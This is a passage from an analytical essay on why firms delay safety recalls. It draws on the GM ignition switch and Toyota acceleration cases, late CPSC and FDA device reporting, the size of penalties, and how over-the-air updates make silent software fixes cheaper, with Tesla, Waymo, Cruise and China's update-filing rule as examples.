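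GM's lawyers pushed the matter forward. By early 2011 some of them knew that several airbag claims involved an "anomaly" in the ignition, which could expose GM to punitive damages. GM settled one of the cases, and in July 2011 the lawyers called a meeting with the safety investigators, which was unusual. Little had happened by March 2012, so they called another. Two weeks later a group of engineers visited a salvage yard, noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, and bought scales made for weighing fish to measure the force. One of them then found the customer complaints and the 2005 bulletin. More careful tests in May 2012 confirmed that the switches were weak.

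GM still waited more than 20 months. Managers wanted an affordable remedy, enough parts, and a full explanation of why newer cars were unaffected. A plaintiff's lawyer supplied the explanation in an April 2013 deposition by showing the engineer X-rays of an old switch and a new one. The engineer denied knowing of any change, but took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. GM's lawyers hired an expert to study the switches for the lawsuit, and the safety investigator understood that the internal investigation should pause until the expert finished. GM settled that suit for $5 million in August 2013.

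In November 2013 GM officials told NHTSA that GM's formal recall process took 13 days on average to reach a decision. The ignition switch had entered that process two days earlier, after about 804 days of investigation, and the decision took almost three more months. During the 20 months, dealers sold about 800 used cars that GM had certified as safe but that had the weak switch, and a 23-year-old man died in Quebec in a Cobalt whose airbag didn't inflate.

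The length of GM's delay depends on when the clock starts.

| Clock starts at | Days until GM notified NHTSA on 7 February 2014 |
|---|---|
| First engineering inquiry, November 2004 | about 3,370 |
| Lawyers' first meeting with investigators, 27 July 2011 | 926 |
| Salvage-yard tests, 22 May 2012 | 626 |
| Committee's decision to recall, 31 January 2014 | 7 |

GM met the five-day deadline if the count starts at the committee's decision, since 7 February was the fifth working day. Prosecutors counted from the spring of 2012 and concluded that GM was about 20 months late. Depending on which awareness date GM chose, its measured delay could have been far above or far below the industry's 465-day average.

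### Who knew, and who was told

GM hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told the Senate that the engineers who studied the problem in 2004 and 2005 didn't understand that turning the key would disable the airbags. By his account, they debated repair costs only because they mistook the problem for an annoyance.

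Valukas also described a company in which many people were partly responsible for the problem and nobody took charge of it. Executives used the term "the GM nod" for when everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. Nobody told the company's top executives about the switch. GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer (NAFUSA, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014).

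The inquiry found that GM's lawyers had shown no urgency but had not taken part in a cover-up, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. They treated the ignition cases as routine and didn't alert the general counsel. When a newly hired lawyer asked in July 2012 why GM hadn't recalled the Cobalt, colleagues said engineers were working on it. GM had separate groups of lawyers for safety and product liability suits, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers. Members of both groups served on the committees that decided whether to settle claims, so this separation can't have been the main obstacle.

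The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the inquiry's findings. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* argues that Valukas ignored 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled models that GM itself had sent to NHTSA, and accepted GM's view that the problem lay only in the airbags. Stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls in the industry, and GM had lost a court case on the issue. Valukas also wasn't disinterested, since prosecutors later addressed GM's settlement agreement to him and two colleagues as the company's lawyers.

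GM also admitted in 2015 that, from 2012, staff took active steps to keep the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. GM's delay therefore seems to have had different causes before and after 2012. A wrong classification and poor communication explain most of the delay up to 2012. After that, GM knew what was wrong and delayed because it wanted to announce the defect and the remedy together.

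Liability both helped and hindered GM's response to the defect. The lawsuits gave GM's engineers crash data, prompted its lawyers to call meetings, and led a plaintiff's expert to discover the hidden part change. But each settlement closed one claim without leading to a recall, and the last lawsuit interrupted the safety investigation. GM's outside lawyers had also warned that records of GM's own investigations would help the plaintiff argue that the company had known about the defect for nine years. Late in 2013, the safety director and a safety lawyer worried about how the timeline would look to NHTSA. This fits Henderson's argument that the longer a firm waits, the less willing it becomes to act, though nobody has shown that this worry slowed the recall.

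### Toyota's unintended acceleration

Disorganisation explains much less of Toyota's delay. Some of its cars accelerated on their own because a loose floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, or because a plastic part inside some pedals could make them stick. The following account comes from *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

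In 2007, while NHTSA was investigating the floor mats, Toyota's own study found that the design of several models made it more likely that the mats would trap the accelerator pedal. Toyota didn't share the result and negotiated a recall of 55,000 mats and no vehicles. Employees congratulated themselves on avoiding a pedal recall that would have cost "upwards of $100 million". Toyota's engineers then wrote a guideline requiring at least 10 millimetres between the pedal and the floor, but the company applied it only to models being fully redesigned, which happened every three to five years.

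In August 2009 a floor mat trapped the accelerator of a Lexus near San Diego, and the car crashed, killing a family of four. Toyota recalled eight models and told customers that it had dealt with the root cause. It had not recalled the Corolla, which its own engineers rated among the worst for trapped pedals.

The sticking pedals had caused trouble in Europe since 2008, and Toyota began changing the part there in the spring of 2009. On 5 October it ordered the same change for new American cars, with a new part number. It cancelled the order on 21 October and told staff to put nothing about the cancellation in writing, so that NHTSA wouldn't learn of the problem. Factories went on installing the old pedals. Toyota left the defect in place, as the theory section predicts when a firm expects a silent fix to reveal the problem. GM's engineer had avoided that risk by keeping the old part number.

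When Toyota finally recalled the pedals in early 2010, it told Congress and NHTSA that it had discovered the American problem in October 2009 and acted within 90 days. It had in fact reproduced the fault in an American pedal that September, and moving the discovery date by a few weeks was enough to make the company look prompt.

Toyota seems to have delayed in 2007 because of repair costs, and to have stayed silent in 2009 because it feared publicity and the regulator. It may also have feared lawsuits, but the evidence for that is weaker.

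### Firms that reported late

*Hazardous Waits* (Lincoln 2008), a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 46 cases since 2002 in which the CPSC had fined a firm for reporting a hazard late. On average, the firms told the agency 993 days after they first learned of the hazard. The fines totalled $20.8 million and averaged $452,000, or about $455 per day of delay.

Many of these firms began fixing their new products before they reported the defect. By November 1999, Hoover had redesigned a vacuum cleaner switch that could catch fire. It also told repairers to replace the switch in any machine that came in, but it reported the hazard only in July 2004, 1,913 days after learning of it. A treadmill manufacturer made three design changes before it filed a full report on machines that sped up on their own to as much as 16.5 miles per hour. The date of an engineering change is therefore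 often a better sign of when a firm knew about a defect than the date it gives the regulator.

The 993-day average covers only firms that the CPSC caught and fined. The National Association of Manufacturers objected that these firms made up about 2 percent of more than 2,000 cases in that period, according to the law blog Legal Examiner. If all the others had reported after ten days, the average for 2,000 cases would have been about 33 days. The association also pointed out that 60 percent of recalls went through a "fast-track" programme and that firms carried out nine in ten of those within 20 days. But the 20 days are counted from when the firm contacts the CPSC, so the figure doesn't show how long firms stayed silent before that.

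Device data avoid some of this selection, because researchers can examine every report a manufacturer filed. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing the date the manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the report arrived. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71 percent of reports met the 30-day limit, 4.5 percent took 31 to 180 days, and 9.1 percent took more than 180 days.

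So 13.6 percent of the reports were late. Another 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates, though most of those may have been on time. Among the reports with usable dates, 16 percent were late. BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports is about twice the number with dates showing they were late, and appears to include all 685,094 reports without a usable date.

Manufacturers filed about 7 percent of death reports late, compared with 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. But they were late with 22.4 percent of dated reports on the riskiest class of device, compared with 6.9 percent on the least risky. A death is easy to recognise as reportable, while a fault in a complicated implant or pump may take longer to interpret.

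Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 percent of the late reports, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Becton Dickinson (BD), which makes infusion pumps, was among the firms with the most. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that BD's late reports came from a review of two million service records, dating back to 2018, that followed an inspection in March 2020. If so, a large share of the late reports came from a firm finding events it had missed, and a firm that never searched its old records would look more punctual.

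Everhart and colleagues recommend warning letters and follow-up enforcement, and argue that firms can meet the deadline, since many reports were filed on time. They couldn't determine why some firms filed late. Their data also can't include events that manufacturers never reported.

### Are the penalties large enough?

GM and Toyota paid far more than any fine for late reporting. GM forfeited $900 million. Its compensation fund paid another $594.5 million for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to CNNMoney (2015), although GM had acknowledged only 15 deaths when it settled with prosecutors. Fortune's *General Motors settles ignition switch cases* (2016) put GM's total penalties and settlements at roughly $2 billion by September 2016. Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle the criminal charge, on top of more than $66 million in earlier NHTSA penalties. It had also paid more than $1 billion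 to resolve civil claims, according to East Idaho News' *US, Toyota Reach $1.2 Billion Settlement over Unintended Acceleration Issue* (2014).

| Case | Cost of a repair or recall | Penalties | Compensation and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | under $1 per new car for a better key | $900 million, plus civil penalties | $594.5 million from the fund, plus lawsuits |
| Toyota | over $100 million avoided in 2007 | $1.2 billion, plus over $66 million | over $1 billion |
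| 46 firms fined by the CPSC | often tens of millions | $452,000 on average | not counted |

Fitting better keys at the factory would have cost GM less than a dollar per car, or under $2.6 million for all 2.6 million cars it eventually recalled. Nobody at GM compared this with $2 billion, because nobody in 2005 expected the deaths. A penalty can't deter a firm from ignoring a danger its staff haven't recognised, though it may give the firm a reason to look harder.

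During the years when GM did know, it risked only a small civil fine. The maximum for a related series of vehicle-safety violations was $16,375,000 in 2012, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Increases in Maximum Civil Penalties* (2012). Spread over 2.6 million cars, that is about $6 per car, and the current maximum of about $139 million would be about $54. Both are well below the roughly $440 per vehicle that the industry spent on recalls in 2016. The CPSC's maximum in Lincoln's study was $1.8 million, which Congress raised to $15 million later in 2008.

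Criminal penalties were far larger, at about $346 per recalled car for GM and $150 for Toyota. But Congress has set no criminal penalty for late reporting, so prosecutors had to charge GM with concealing facts from the government and with wire fraud, partly because it had given false assurances to used-car buyers. A carmaker that waited just as long but made no false statements might face only the civil maximum, so a firm hiding a defect has good reason to say as little as possible.

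Prosecutors also reward firms that cooperate after discovery. They credited GM for its quick internal investigation, voluntary disclosures and compensation fund, and agreed to drop the charges after three years if it kept to the agreement. This encourages a firm to confess once investigators have arrived, but lowers the expected penalty for staying silent until then.

Most NHTSA cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the firm pays a penalty and accepts conditions such as closer supervision. In May 2014 GM agreed to pay NHTSA $35 million, then the legal maximum, for reporting its ignition switch defect late. In 2020 Hyundai and Kia accepted orders totalling $210 million over late engine recalls, but paid only $81 million in cash at the outset. They had to spend part of the rest on safety work and would owe the remainder only if they broke the agreement.

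The Hyundai and Kia case also led to NHTSA's first whistleblower award. In 2021 the agency paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer. A 2015 law lets car industry employees and contractors who report hidden defects receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects, if those exceed $1 million. At today's maximum fine, an award could reach almost $42 million.

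Unlike larger fines, rewards for employees who report defects make the regulator more likely to find out. By December 2013, everyone working on GM's ignition switch understood that a recall was inevitable, and any of them could have told NHTSA. A reward would have helped less in 2005, when most of the engineers believed they had nothing to report.

Judging by its sales, GM seems to have suffered little of the harm that firms fear from disclosure. It recalled more than 30 million vehicles in 2014, many of them for other faulty ignition switches, and its American sales still rose by 5.3 percent, according to Michigan Public (2015). The industry set a record for recalls that year, perhaps because carmakers were more afraid of penalties, or because they were clearing their backlogs while the public was already used to hearing about recalls.

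### The regulator's own delays

A firm's chance of getting away with silence depends partly on how fast the regulator works. NHTSA considered investigating the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and again in 2010. According to Cho and colleagues, it declined both times because it saw no clear trend and thought an investigation would take too long and cost too much. In 2010, its defects office had 57 employees to handle about 35,000 complaints a year, or more than 600 each.

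Damavandi and Astvansh note that US Department of Transportation audits in 2015 and 2023 found deficiencies in how NHTSA received and analysed reports of harm. The GM case suggests that more data alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because GM had already sent NHTSA the 2,004 death and injury claims that the Center for Auto Safety counted. In July 2013, NHTSA's head of defect investigations complained to GM that it was "slow to act" on safety defects, without yet knowing about the switch.

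The CPSC was slow too. In Lincoln's 46 cases, it took an average of at least 209 days to warn the public after learning of a hazard. It had a report on leaking oil lines in Polaris all-terrain vehicles for at least 776 days before announcing a recall, and the leaks eventually caused 42 fires and 18 injuries. One reason for the delays was that manufacturers could sue to block publication, so the agency usually negotiated announcements with them. Lincoln wanted Congress to let the agency publish at once. Nancy Nord, then the agency's acting head, replied that firms would stop reporting hazards if it had that power. Her objection is an untested version of the argument that a recall invites lawsuits.

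### Scandals as evidence

The GM and Toyota cases became famous because people died, the firms had hidden what they knew, and prosecutors obtained the documents. The files show how a firm can come to delay a recall, but not how often firms do. Most defects never cause a death, and engineers at every carmaker reject cheap improvements that turn out not to matter, so the memo about the Cobalt's key probably looked routine in 2005.

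The cases also lack a comparison. GM faced the same courts and had the same lawyers for its other defects. By its own figures, it took an average of 84 days in 2012 to go from identifying an issue to carrying out a recall. If those figures are roughly right, fear of liability can't by itself explain why the ignition switch took so much longer.

Silence cost GM and Toyota billions of dollars, but the average fine in Lincoln's cases was less than half a million, and a firm that nobody catches pays nothing.

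## Over-the-air updates: cheaper repairs and the new option of a silent fix

When GM finally recalled its ignition switch, it needed new parts, dealers to fit them and owners willing to make the trip. Many defects in newer cars are in software, which the manufacturer can correct with an over-the-air update that the car downloads through a mobile network or Wi-Fi. This removes most of the repair cost, so the firm has less reason to leave a defect in place. The firm can still face lawsuits and bad publicity, though, and an update lets it fix every car without telling anyone why.

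### How a remote recall works

Tesla carried out the first widely recognised remote recall in 2014, over voltage fluctuations that could start fires, according to AutoSoftToday's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026). The manufacturer writes and tests new software, then sends it to the cars. The owner often does nothing, but may have to tap a few buttons on the touchscreen. The engineering consultancy Exponent explains that software now runs the brakes, engine and driver-assistance systems as well as the music and maps.

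Not every manufacturer can update all of those systems remotely. Toyota recalled more than 500,000 cars for software problems in 2022 and fixed none of them over the air, although it regularly updated their entertainment systems that way, according to ABI Research's *By 2028, Automakers Will Save US$1.5 Billion Using Over-the-Air Updates* (2023).

An over-the-air recall requires the same paperwork as a workshop repair. The firm reports the defect to NHTSA, which publishes the recall. The firm then files progress reports for eight quarters and annual reports for three more years. It must also send each owner a first-class letter, even if the car already has the new software. Adam Raviv, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, points out that owners may not know about the recall until that letter arrives, possibly well after the fix. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed that manufacturers also notify owners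 electronically.

### Why US law still calls it a recall

In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes "physical recalls" from "virtual recalls" but explains that both carry the same legal duties. If a condition poses an unreasonable risk to safety or violates a specific safety standard, the manufacturer must notify NHTSA and correct it. This is a recall wherever the repair takes place.

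Many updates are not recalls, because a firm may add a feature or make a reasonably safe system safer without notifying NHTSA. Suppose an update makes a car brake sooner for cyclists. If the old braking was not reasonably safe, the update is the remedy for a defect, and the firm has five working days to report it. The firm is the first to judge whether the old braking was reasonably safe, and it has an interest in deciding that it was.

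Before remote updates, firms rarely paid to bring a million cars into workshops for a small improvement, so a big repair campaign was a sign that something might be wrong. Now that cars receive improvements all the time, a safety fix can go out among them without looking unusual.

Raviv, a lawyer who knows how NHTSA works, advises manufacturers to document each decision and, when it is unclear whether an update counts as a recall, to consider treating it as one, since a regulator may later do so. A firm that thinks NHTSA will never ask about the update has less reason to follow this advice.

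### What a remote repair saves

ABI Research, a market research firm, estimated that in-person software recalls cost carmakers about half a billion dollars a year in the United States. Nearly 10 million cars had software-related recalls in 2022, and almost half of those needed a dealer visit, so the estimate works out to a little over $100 per car repaired at a dealer. AutoSoftToday, a recall tracker run by the consultancy Envorso, puts a dealer's labour at $100 to $150 per visit.

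The software supplier Perforce reports a much larger saving, with the cost per vehicle falling from $500 to $66.50 for a one-gigabyte update, but that estimate comes from Harman, which sells remote-update software. The eSync Alliance, which promotes a shared platform for such updates, calculates in *Automakers lose $900 million in recalls* (2023) that carmakers in the United States and Europe lose more than $900 million a year on workshop recalls they could have done remotely. All these sources have some interest in reporting large savings. A saving of about $100 per car is the most believable, because two separate estimates roughly agree on it.

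Now that manufacturers can make some repairs over the air, mailing recall letters to owners is a noticeable part of a recall's cost. AutoSoftToday estimates $2 to $5 per mailing, or $2 million to $5 million for a million cars. A manufacturer that fixes the defect silently avoids this cost.

### How many cars get the fix

Owners often ignore recalls because visiting a workshop is inconvenient. According to NHTSA, about 40 percent gave inconvenience as the main reason in a 2018 survey, and a more recent survey found about the same share. The Government Accountability Office's *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024) reports that, according to NHTSA officials, remote recalls have very high completion rates because owners have so little to do.

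NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* covers individual recalls after eight quarters. Tesla's five largest recalls on the list, all software fixes, reached 96.5 to 99.7 percent of the cars. Its seven smaller recalls, which mostly involved physical parts, reached 69 to 89 percent. Remote recalls by GM and Volvo reached 95.4 and 99.5 percent.

Comparing these completion rates with the 65.8 percent average for all vehicle recalls would overstate the gain from remote repair, because cars that can update themselves are mostly new, and about 87 percent of recalled new cars already get repaired. For now, the gain is closer to 10 percentage points than to 30. It may grow as these cars age, since an old car can still download software.

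Tesla's recall of 362,758 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" software reached a completion rate of 96.5 percent, leaving about 12,700 unrepaired. NHTSA warns against comparing recall campaigns, because parts shortages slow some of them. It also can't verify the number of repairs that manufacturers report, according to its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). The same report lists recalls with remote remedies as high-risk, along with those involving air bags and school buses.

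### How common remote recalls have become

Raviv counts five remote recalls in 2020 and 24 in 2024. The 2024 total is only 2.5 percent of vehicle recalls, but some remote recalls are huge. The figures below come from NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) and include recalls that manufacturers fixed only partly by remote update.

| Year | Vehicles in remote recalls | Share of all vehicles recalled | Tesla's part of the remote total |
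|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.96 million | 7% | 1% |
| 2022 | 5.23 million | 17% | 72% |
| 2023 | 2.68 million | 8% | 96% |
| 2024 | 6.79 million | 23% | 75% |
| 2025 | 4.40 million | 15% | 15% |

The totals vary widely because one or two campaigns can largely determine a year's figure. They don't show steady growth, but they show that remote repair is no longer mainly a Tesla practice. Early 2026 looks similar. AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics* (2026) reports that remote updates covered 85 percent of the 6.4 million vehicles in software recalls up to 10 March, and that a single Ford recall accounted for 4.4 million of the 6.4 million.

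Software recalls as a whole are harder to count. AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* lists 232 in 2025, covering 17.9 million vehicles, and remote repair was available for 42 of those recalls. Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) reports that the firm Recall Masters counted only 119 for the same year, covering 8.19 million vehicles. The two counts must use different definitions. AutoSoftToday's list includes a recall for cracked fuel injectors, apparently because Ford first tried to fix the problem with software.

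### Fixes that need fixing

Manufacturers that can send updates quickly may be tempted to release them before they are ready. AutoSoftToday classes 31 of the 232 software recalls (13.4 percent) as "rework", meaning the manufacturer needed more than one attempt. A remote update to the anti-lock brakes of Ford's electric Mach-E caused a loss of power brake assistance, which then required its own recall.

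The 13.4 percent figure is rough. The same article attributes 45 rework recalls in 2025 to Ford alone, which can't be right if the whole industry had 31. It also puts software recalls at 15 percent of all recalls, but 232 of NHTSA's total of 997 is 23 percent. Elsewhere the tracker reports 343 reworked recalls over four years, an average of 86 a year. It gives no failure rate for mechanical repairs, which also fail. So the tracker doesn't show whether software fixes fail more often than other fixes, or whether remote fixes fail more often than those done at a dealer.

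Individual cases are better evidence because anyone can check them against NHTSA's records. In May 2025 Volvo recalled 413,151 cars whose rear-view camera image might not appear. In December it recalled all of them again, which reset the completion rate from 92.56 percent to zero. AutoSoftToday reports that every repaired car needed a second visit to a dealer. But NHTSA's total for Volvo could be as large as it is only if it counts both campaigns as at least partly remote, so the 4.40 million for 2025 includes the same cars twice.

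Ford's fuel injectors, which could crack, leak fuel and start a fire, are the more worrying case. Ford relied on software alone in 2022, 2024 and early 2025. The fifth recall in the series, covering 694,271 vehicles, added new injectors, but NHTSA still listed it as having no available remedy in February 2026.

A firm can report a defect promptly but choose a software remedy because it is cheap, even though the part needs replacing. The simple choice between reporting, fixing silently and waiting does not cover this case. AutoSoftToday attributes 15 percent of failed software fixes to defects that also needed new hardware. Such a recall counts as on time in the statistics, although the owner may wait years for a repair that works.

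### The comparison in millions

Suppose a firm has sold a million cars with a software defect, and a workshop repair costs $100 per car. In millions of dollars, the repair cost R is 100. The disclosure cost D is 50, the penalty for concealment F is 100, and the further liability from leaving the defect in place, h, is 60. The chance w that someone finds out about a firm that waits is 0.3. The formulas are those of the theory section:

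- Reporting costs R + D = 100 + 50 = 150.
- Waiting costs h + w(R + D + F) = 60 + 0.3 × 250 = 135.

So the firm waits. It could repair the cars in workshops without reporting the defect, but this would be hard to hide because thousands of mechanics would know and carmakers must give NHTSA copies of the bulletins they send to dealers. If the chance of discovery s is 0.5, a silent workshop fix has an expected cost of 100 + 0.5 × 150 = 175.

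Now suppose the firm can send the repair remotely for $1 per car, and the chance that someone recognises the update as a safety fix is 0.2.

- Reporting costs 1 + 50 = 51.
- Waiting costs 60 + 0.3 × 151, or about 105.
- A silent fix costs 1 + 0.2 × 150 = 31.

Waiting used to be the firm's cheapest choice and is now its most expensive, but fixing the defect silently costs the firm 20 less than reporting it.

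| Case | Report | Silent fix | Wait | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop repair (R = 100, s = 0.5) | 150 | 175 | 135 | wait |
| Remote repair (R = 1, s = 0.2) | 51 | 31 | 105 | silent fix |
| Remote repair at Harman's price (R = 66.5) | 117 | 97 | 125 | silent fix |
| Remote, silent fixes easier to spot (s = 0.4) | 51 | 61 | 105 | report |
| Remote, larger penalty (F = 250) | 51 | 61 | 150 | report |
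| Remote, smaller disclosure cost (D = 20) | 21 | 25 | 96 | report |

The answer is the same in the row with Harman's price, so it doesn't depend on the repair being almost free. Reporting becomes the better choice for the firm if the chance of discovery is above one in three, the penalty is above $200 million, or the disclosure cost is below $25 million.

In the theory section's example, when the regulator got better only at spotting silent fixes, the firm went back to leaving the defect in place. Here it doesn't, because waiting now costs twice as much as reporting. The difference comes from the disclosure cost. With a $1 repair and the other starting values, reporting beats waiting as long as disclosure costs less than about $128 million. Disclosing a defect with thousands of potential lawsuits could cost far more, and a firm that can't hide its fix may then prefer not to send one.

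All of these numbers except the repair costs are guesses. The chance of discovery matters most, and over-the-air updates could raise or lower it. An update leaves a dated record on the firm's servers and in every car, which makes it much easier to establish when the firm acted than it was with GM's unchanged part number. But investigators first have to suspect that one update among dozens concealed a defect.

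### The 2021 letter to Tesla

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation after several Teslas crashed into parked emergency vehicles. The investigation covered 765,000 cars and a dozen crashes that injured 17 people and killed one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021).

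In late September 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars an update that helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but it filed no recall. On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice for any remote update that mitigates an unreasonable safety risk. The five-working-day deadline runs from when the firm "knew or should have known" of the defect, so a firm can't delay it by declining to decide whether a defect exists.

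NHTSA then asked for information that would show whether the update was a silent fix. Tesla had to provide a chronology of the events and studies that led to the update, list the incidents that prompted it, and assess whether each crash under investigation would have gone differently with the new software. It had to say whether it would file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons. The penalties mentioned in the letter, up to $114,954,525, were for failing to answer the questions.

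Tesla had reason to see the update as an improvement, because Autopilot requires an attentive driver, who should see a fire engine and avoid it. NHTSA could reply that a system known to run into fire engines poses an unreasonable risk whatever the driver is supposed to do. Neither position is absurd, so a firm that wants to avoid a recall can plausibly call its update an improvement rather than a remedy.

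Tesla has sometimes fixed safety defects remotely without telling NHTSA or owners that a recall was under way, according to The Conversation.

In the Autopilot case, NHTSA reacted within about three weeks, but it was already investigating these crashes. The chance of discovery is probably lower for an update nobody is looking for.

The larger dispute took much longer. NHTSA had upgraded its investigation by August 2022 (NHTSA, 2022). In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles after regulators found that Autopilot didn't do enough to guard against misuse, according to Autoblog's *How Over-the-Air Updates Like Tesla's Are Changing the Recall Game*. Tesla fixed them remotely, and the following April NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The recall came about 28 months after the investigation began. That time was spent determining whether there was a defect,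 and remote repair doesn't speed up that step.

### Robotaxis and late crash reports

Driverless taxis should be the easiest vehicles to correct, because the company that writes the software often runs the fleet and doesn't have to persuade owners to accept a fix. NHTSA lists recalls by four developers of such vehicles between 2022 and 2025: Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox.

Waymo fixed its cars before it announced its first recall. In December 2023 two of them hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days later, finished in January, and announced the recall in February. In a workshop recall, the public usually hears of the defect before the repair. Waymo's announcement came after the danger was over, so the recall mainly served to put the defect on record.

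Cruise had the same technical advantages but still concealed part of a crash from NHTSA. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise's early report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company recalled the software in 950 cars the next month, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It was protecting its reputation and its permits, which a cheap repair would not have protected.

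Tesla has also been slow to report information that costs almost nothing to send. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. In October 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry after finding many Tesla reports of crashes that had happened at least several months earlier. The inquiry doesn't establish that Tesla delayed them on purpose.

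### China's filing rule

China relies less on the firm's own judgement. Since late 2020 its recall authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, has required carmakers to file their remote updates with it, including those the firm considers technical service rather than recalls. A firm that removes a defect remotely must file a recall plan, and must recall the cars again if the update fails or creates a new defect. In 2025 the authority and the industry ministry also moved to ban carmakers from using updates to conceal defects or escape responsibility.

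The filing duty adds more than the ban does, because concealing a defect was already illegal. Under the American rule, a firm that calls its safety fix an improvement sends NHTSA nothing. In China it must file the update with the regulator, along with a description that may later prove false. In the comparison, this raises s by an amount that depends on how well officials pick out the safety fixes from a large number of routine updates. NHTSA's defects office, already stretched by complaints, would need many more people to do that.

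### Does the word "recall" punish quick fixes?

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has objected for years to calling remote updates recalls. Others in the industry agree, as the titles of CleanTechnica's *Is Recall Really the Right Word* (2022) and WardsAuto's *Is It Time to Rebrand 'Recall'?* (2024) suggest. WardsAuto points to three Tesla recalls in the United States and China in late 2023 and early 2024, which covered almost 4 million vehicles. The vast majority did not have to be taken in for repair.

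The word "recall" makes people think of a car that has to go back to the dealer. A firm that corrects a defect overnight gets the same headline as one that leaves its customers waiting a year for parts. If the headline reduces sales, the firm loses money by reporting the defect and gets no credit for fixing it quickly. This argument should be taken seriously, because in the comparison above a lower disclosure cost does lead the firm to report.

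Smith replies that an easier fix doesn't make a defect less serious. A car that may not brake is as dangerous before a software update as it is before a part is replaced. He does think reporters should say at the start when a recall is virtual, and he finds the rule about letters for completed recalls "a tad anachronistic".

One of the two proposals at the center of this dispute is for NHTSA to keep every recall duty and change only the label. NHTSA took a step in that direction in December 2024, when it formally distinguished a remote recall from an in-person one for the first time, in a Tesla recall of nearly 700,000 vehicles, according to Dealership Guy's *Latest Tesla software update sees key change to recall reporting* (2024). The public loses nothing from a new label, but it probably won't change many disclosure decisions either, because most of the cost of disclosing a serious defect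 comes from lawsuits, and a plaintiff's lawyer will read the notice whatever NHTSA calls it.

The other proposal would exempt remote fixes from the duties themselves, which would make silent fixes legal. NHTSA would lose the chronology of what the firm knew and a way to check whether the update worked. Owners who had already crashed would lose the notice that might explain the crash.

### Do remote updates bring recalls forward?

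No published study appears to isolate the effect of remote updates on the time to recall, so the evidence on speed is indirect. The nearest work, Luchetta and Tesi's master's thesis *Over-the-air updates for Connected Cars* (2023), models how much customers gain from remote updates in a safety recall.

Some evidence suggests that remote repair should encourage earlier disclosure. Rupp and Taylor found that manufacturers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls themselves. Parts also cause delays. Between 2021 and 2025, about a fifth of recalls had no final remedy within 60 days of the firm's report, and those recalls covered 47 percent of the vehicles, according to NHTSA. A firm that wants to announce a defect and its remedy together, as GM did, can do so sooner if it doesn't have to manufacture anything.

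Autoblog also reports that American carmakers used to avoid announcing recalls until regulators urged them to, and now announce them even for minor problems. But the large penalties after the GM and Toyota cases could equally explain that change.

Tesla's 28 months suggest the opposite, but one disputed case is weak evidence. The case concerned how drivers behave, and a plain software bug would have been easier to agree on.

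A simple comparison of remote and workshop recalls would be biased. Connected cars send data back to the manufacturer, which may therefore notice defects sooner, and software faults may be quicker to diagnose than cracked metal. Remote recalls would then look faster even if cheaper repairs had no effect on manufacturers' decisions. The comparison would also leave out silent fixes, which don't appear in recall data.

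Rear-view cameras might offer a fairer test. AutoSoftToday counts 45 recalls in 2025 for cameras that broke the federal visibility standard, with similar faults at several manufacturers. Some of those firms could send a fix remotely and others needed dealers. A researcher could take the dates from the chronologies that the firms file with NHTSA, as Astvansh, Ball and Josefy did for recalls up to 2018, and compare how long each group waited after becoming aware of the fault. But a blank camera screen clearly violates the standard, which leaves firms little room to argue that nothing is wrong. The comparison would therefore be more informative about the effect of repair costs than about defects like Autopilot's, where the dispute is over whether a defect exists.

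## Software vendors: does the threat of publicity speed up fixes?

Software companies were sending fixes over the internet long before carmakers did, so their record shows what still causes delay when a repair is cheap to deliver. They have also faced little product liability, because licence terms usually exclude it and American courts have seldom held a vendor liable for a security flaw. An EU directive will change this by applying strict liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Until now, though, disclosing a flaw has hurt vendors mostly through embarrassment and attacks on their customers.

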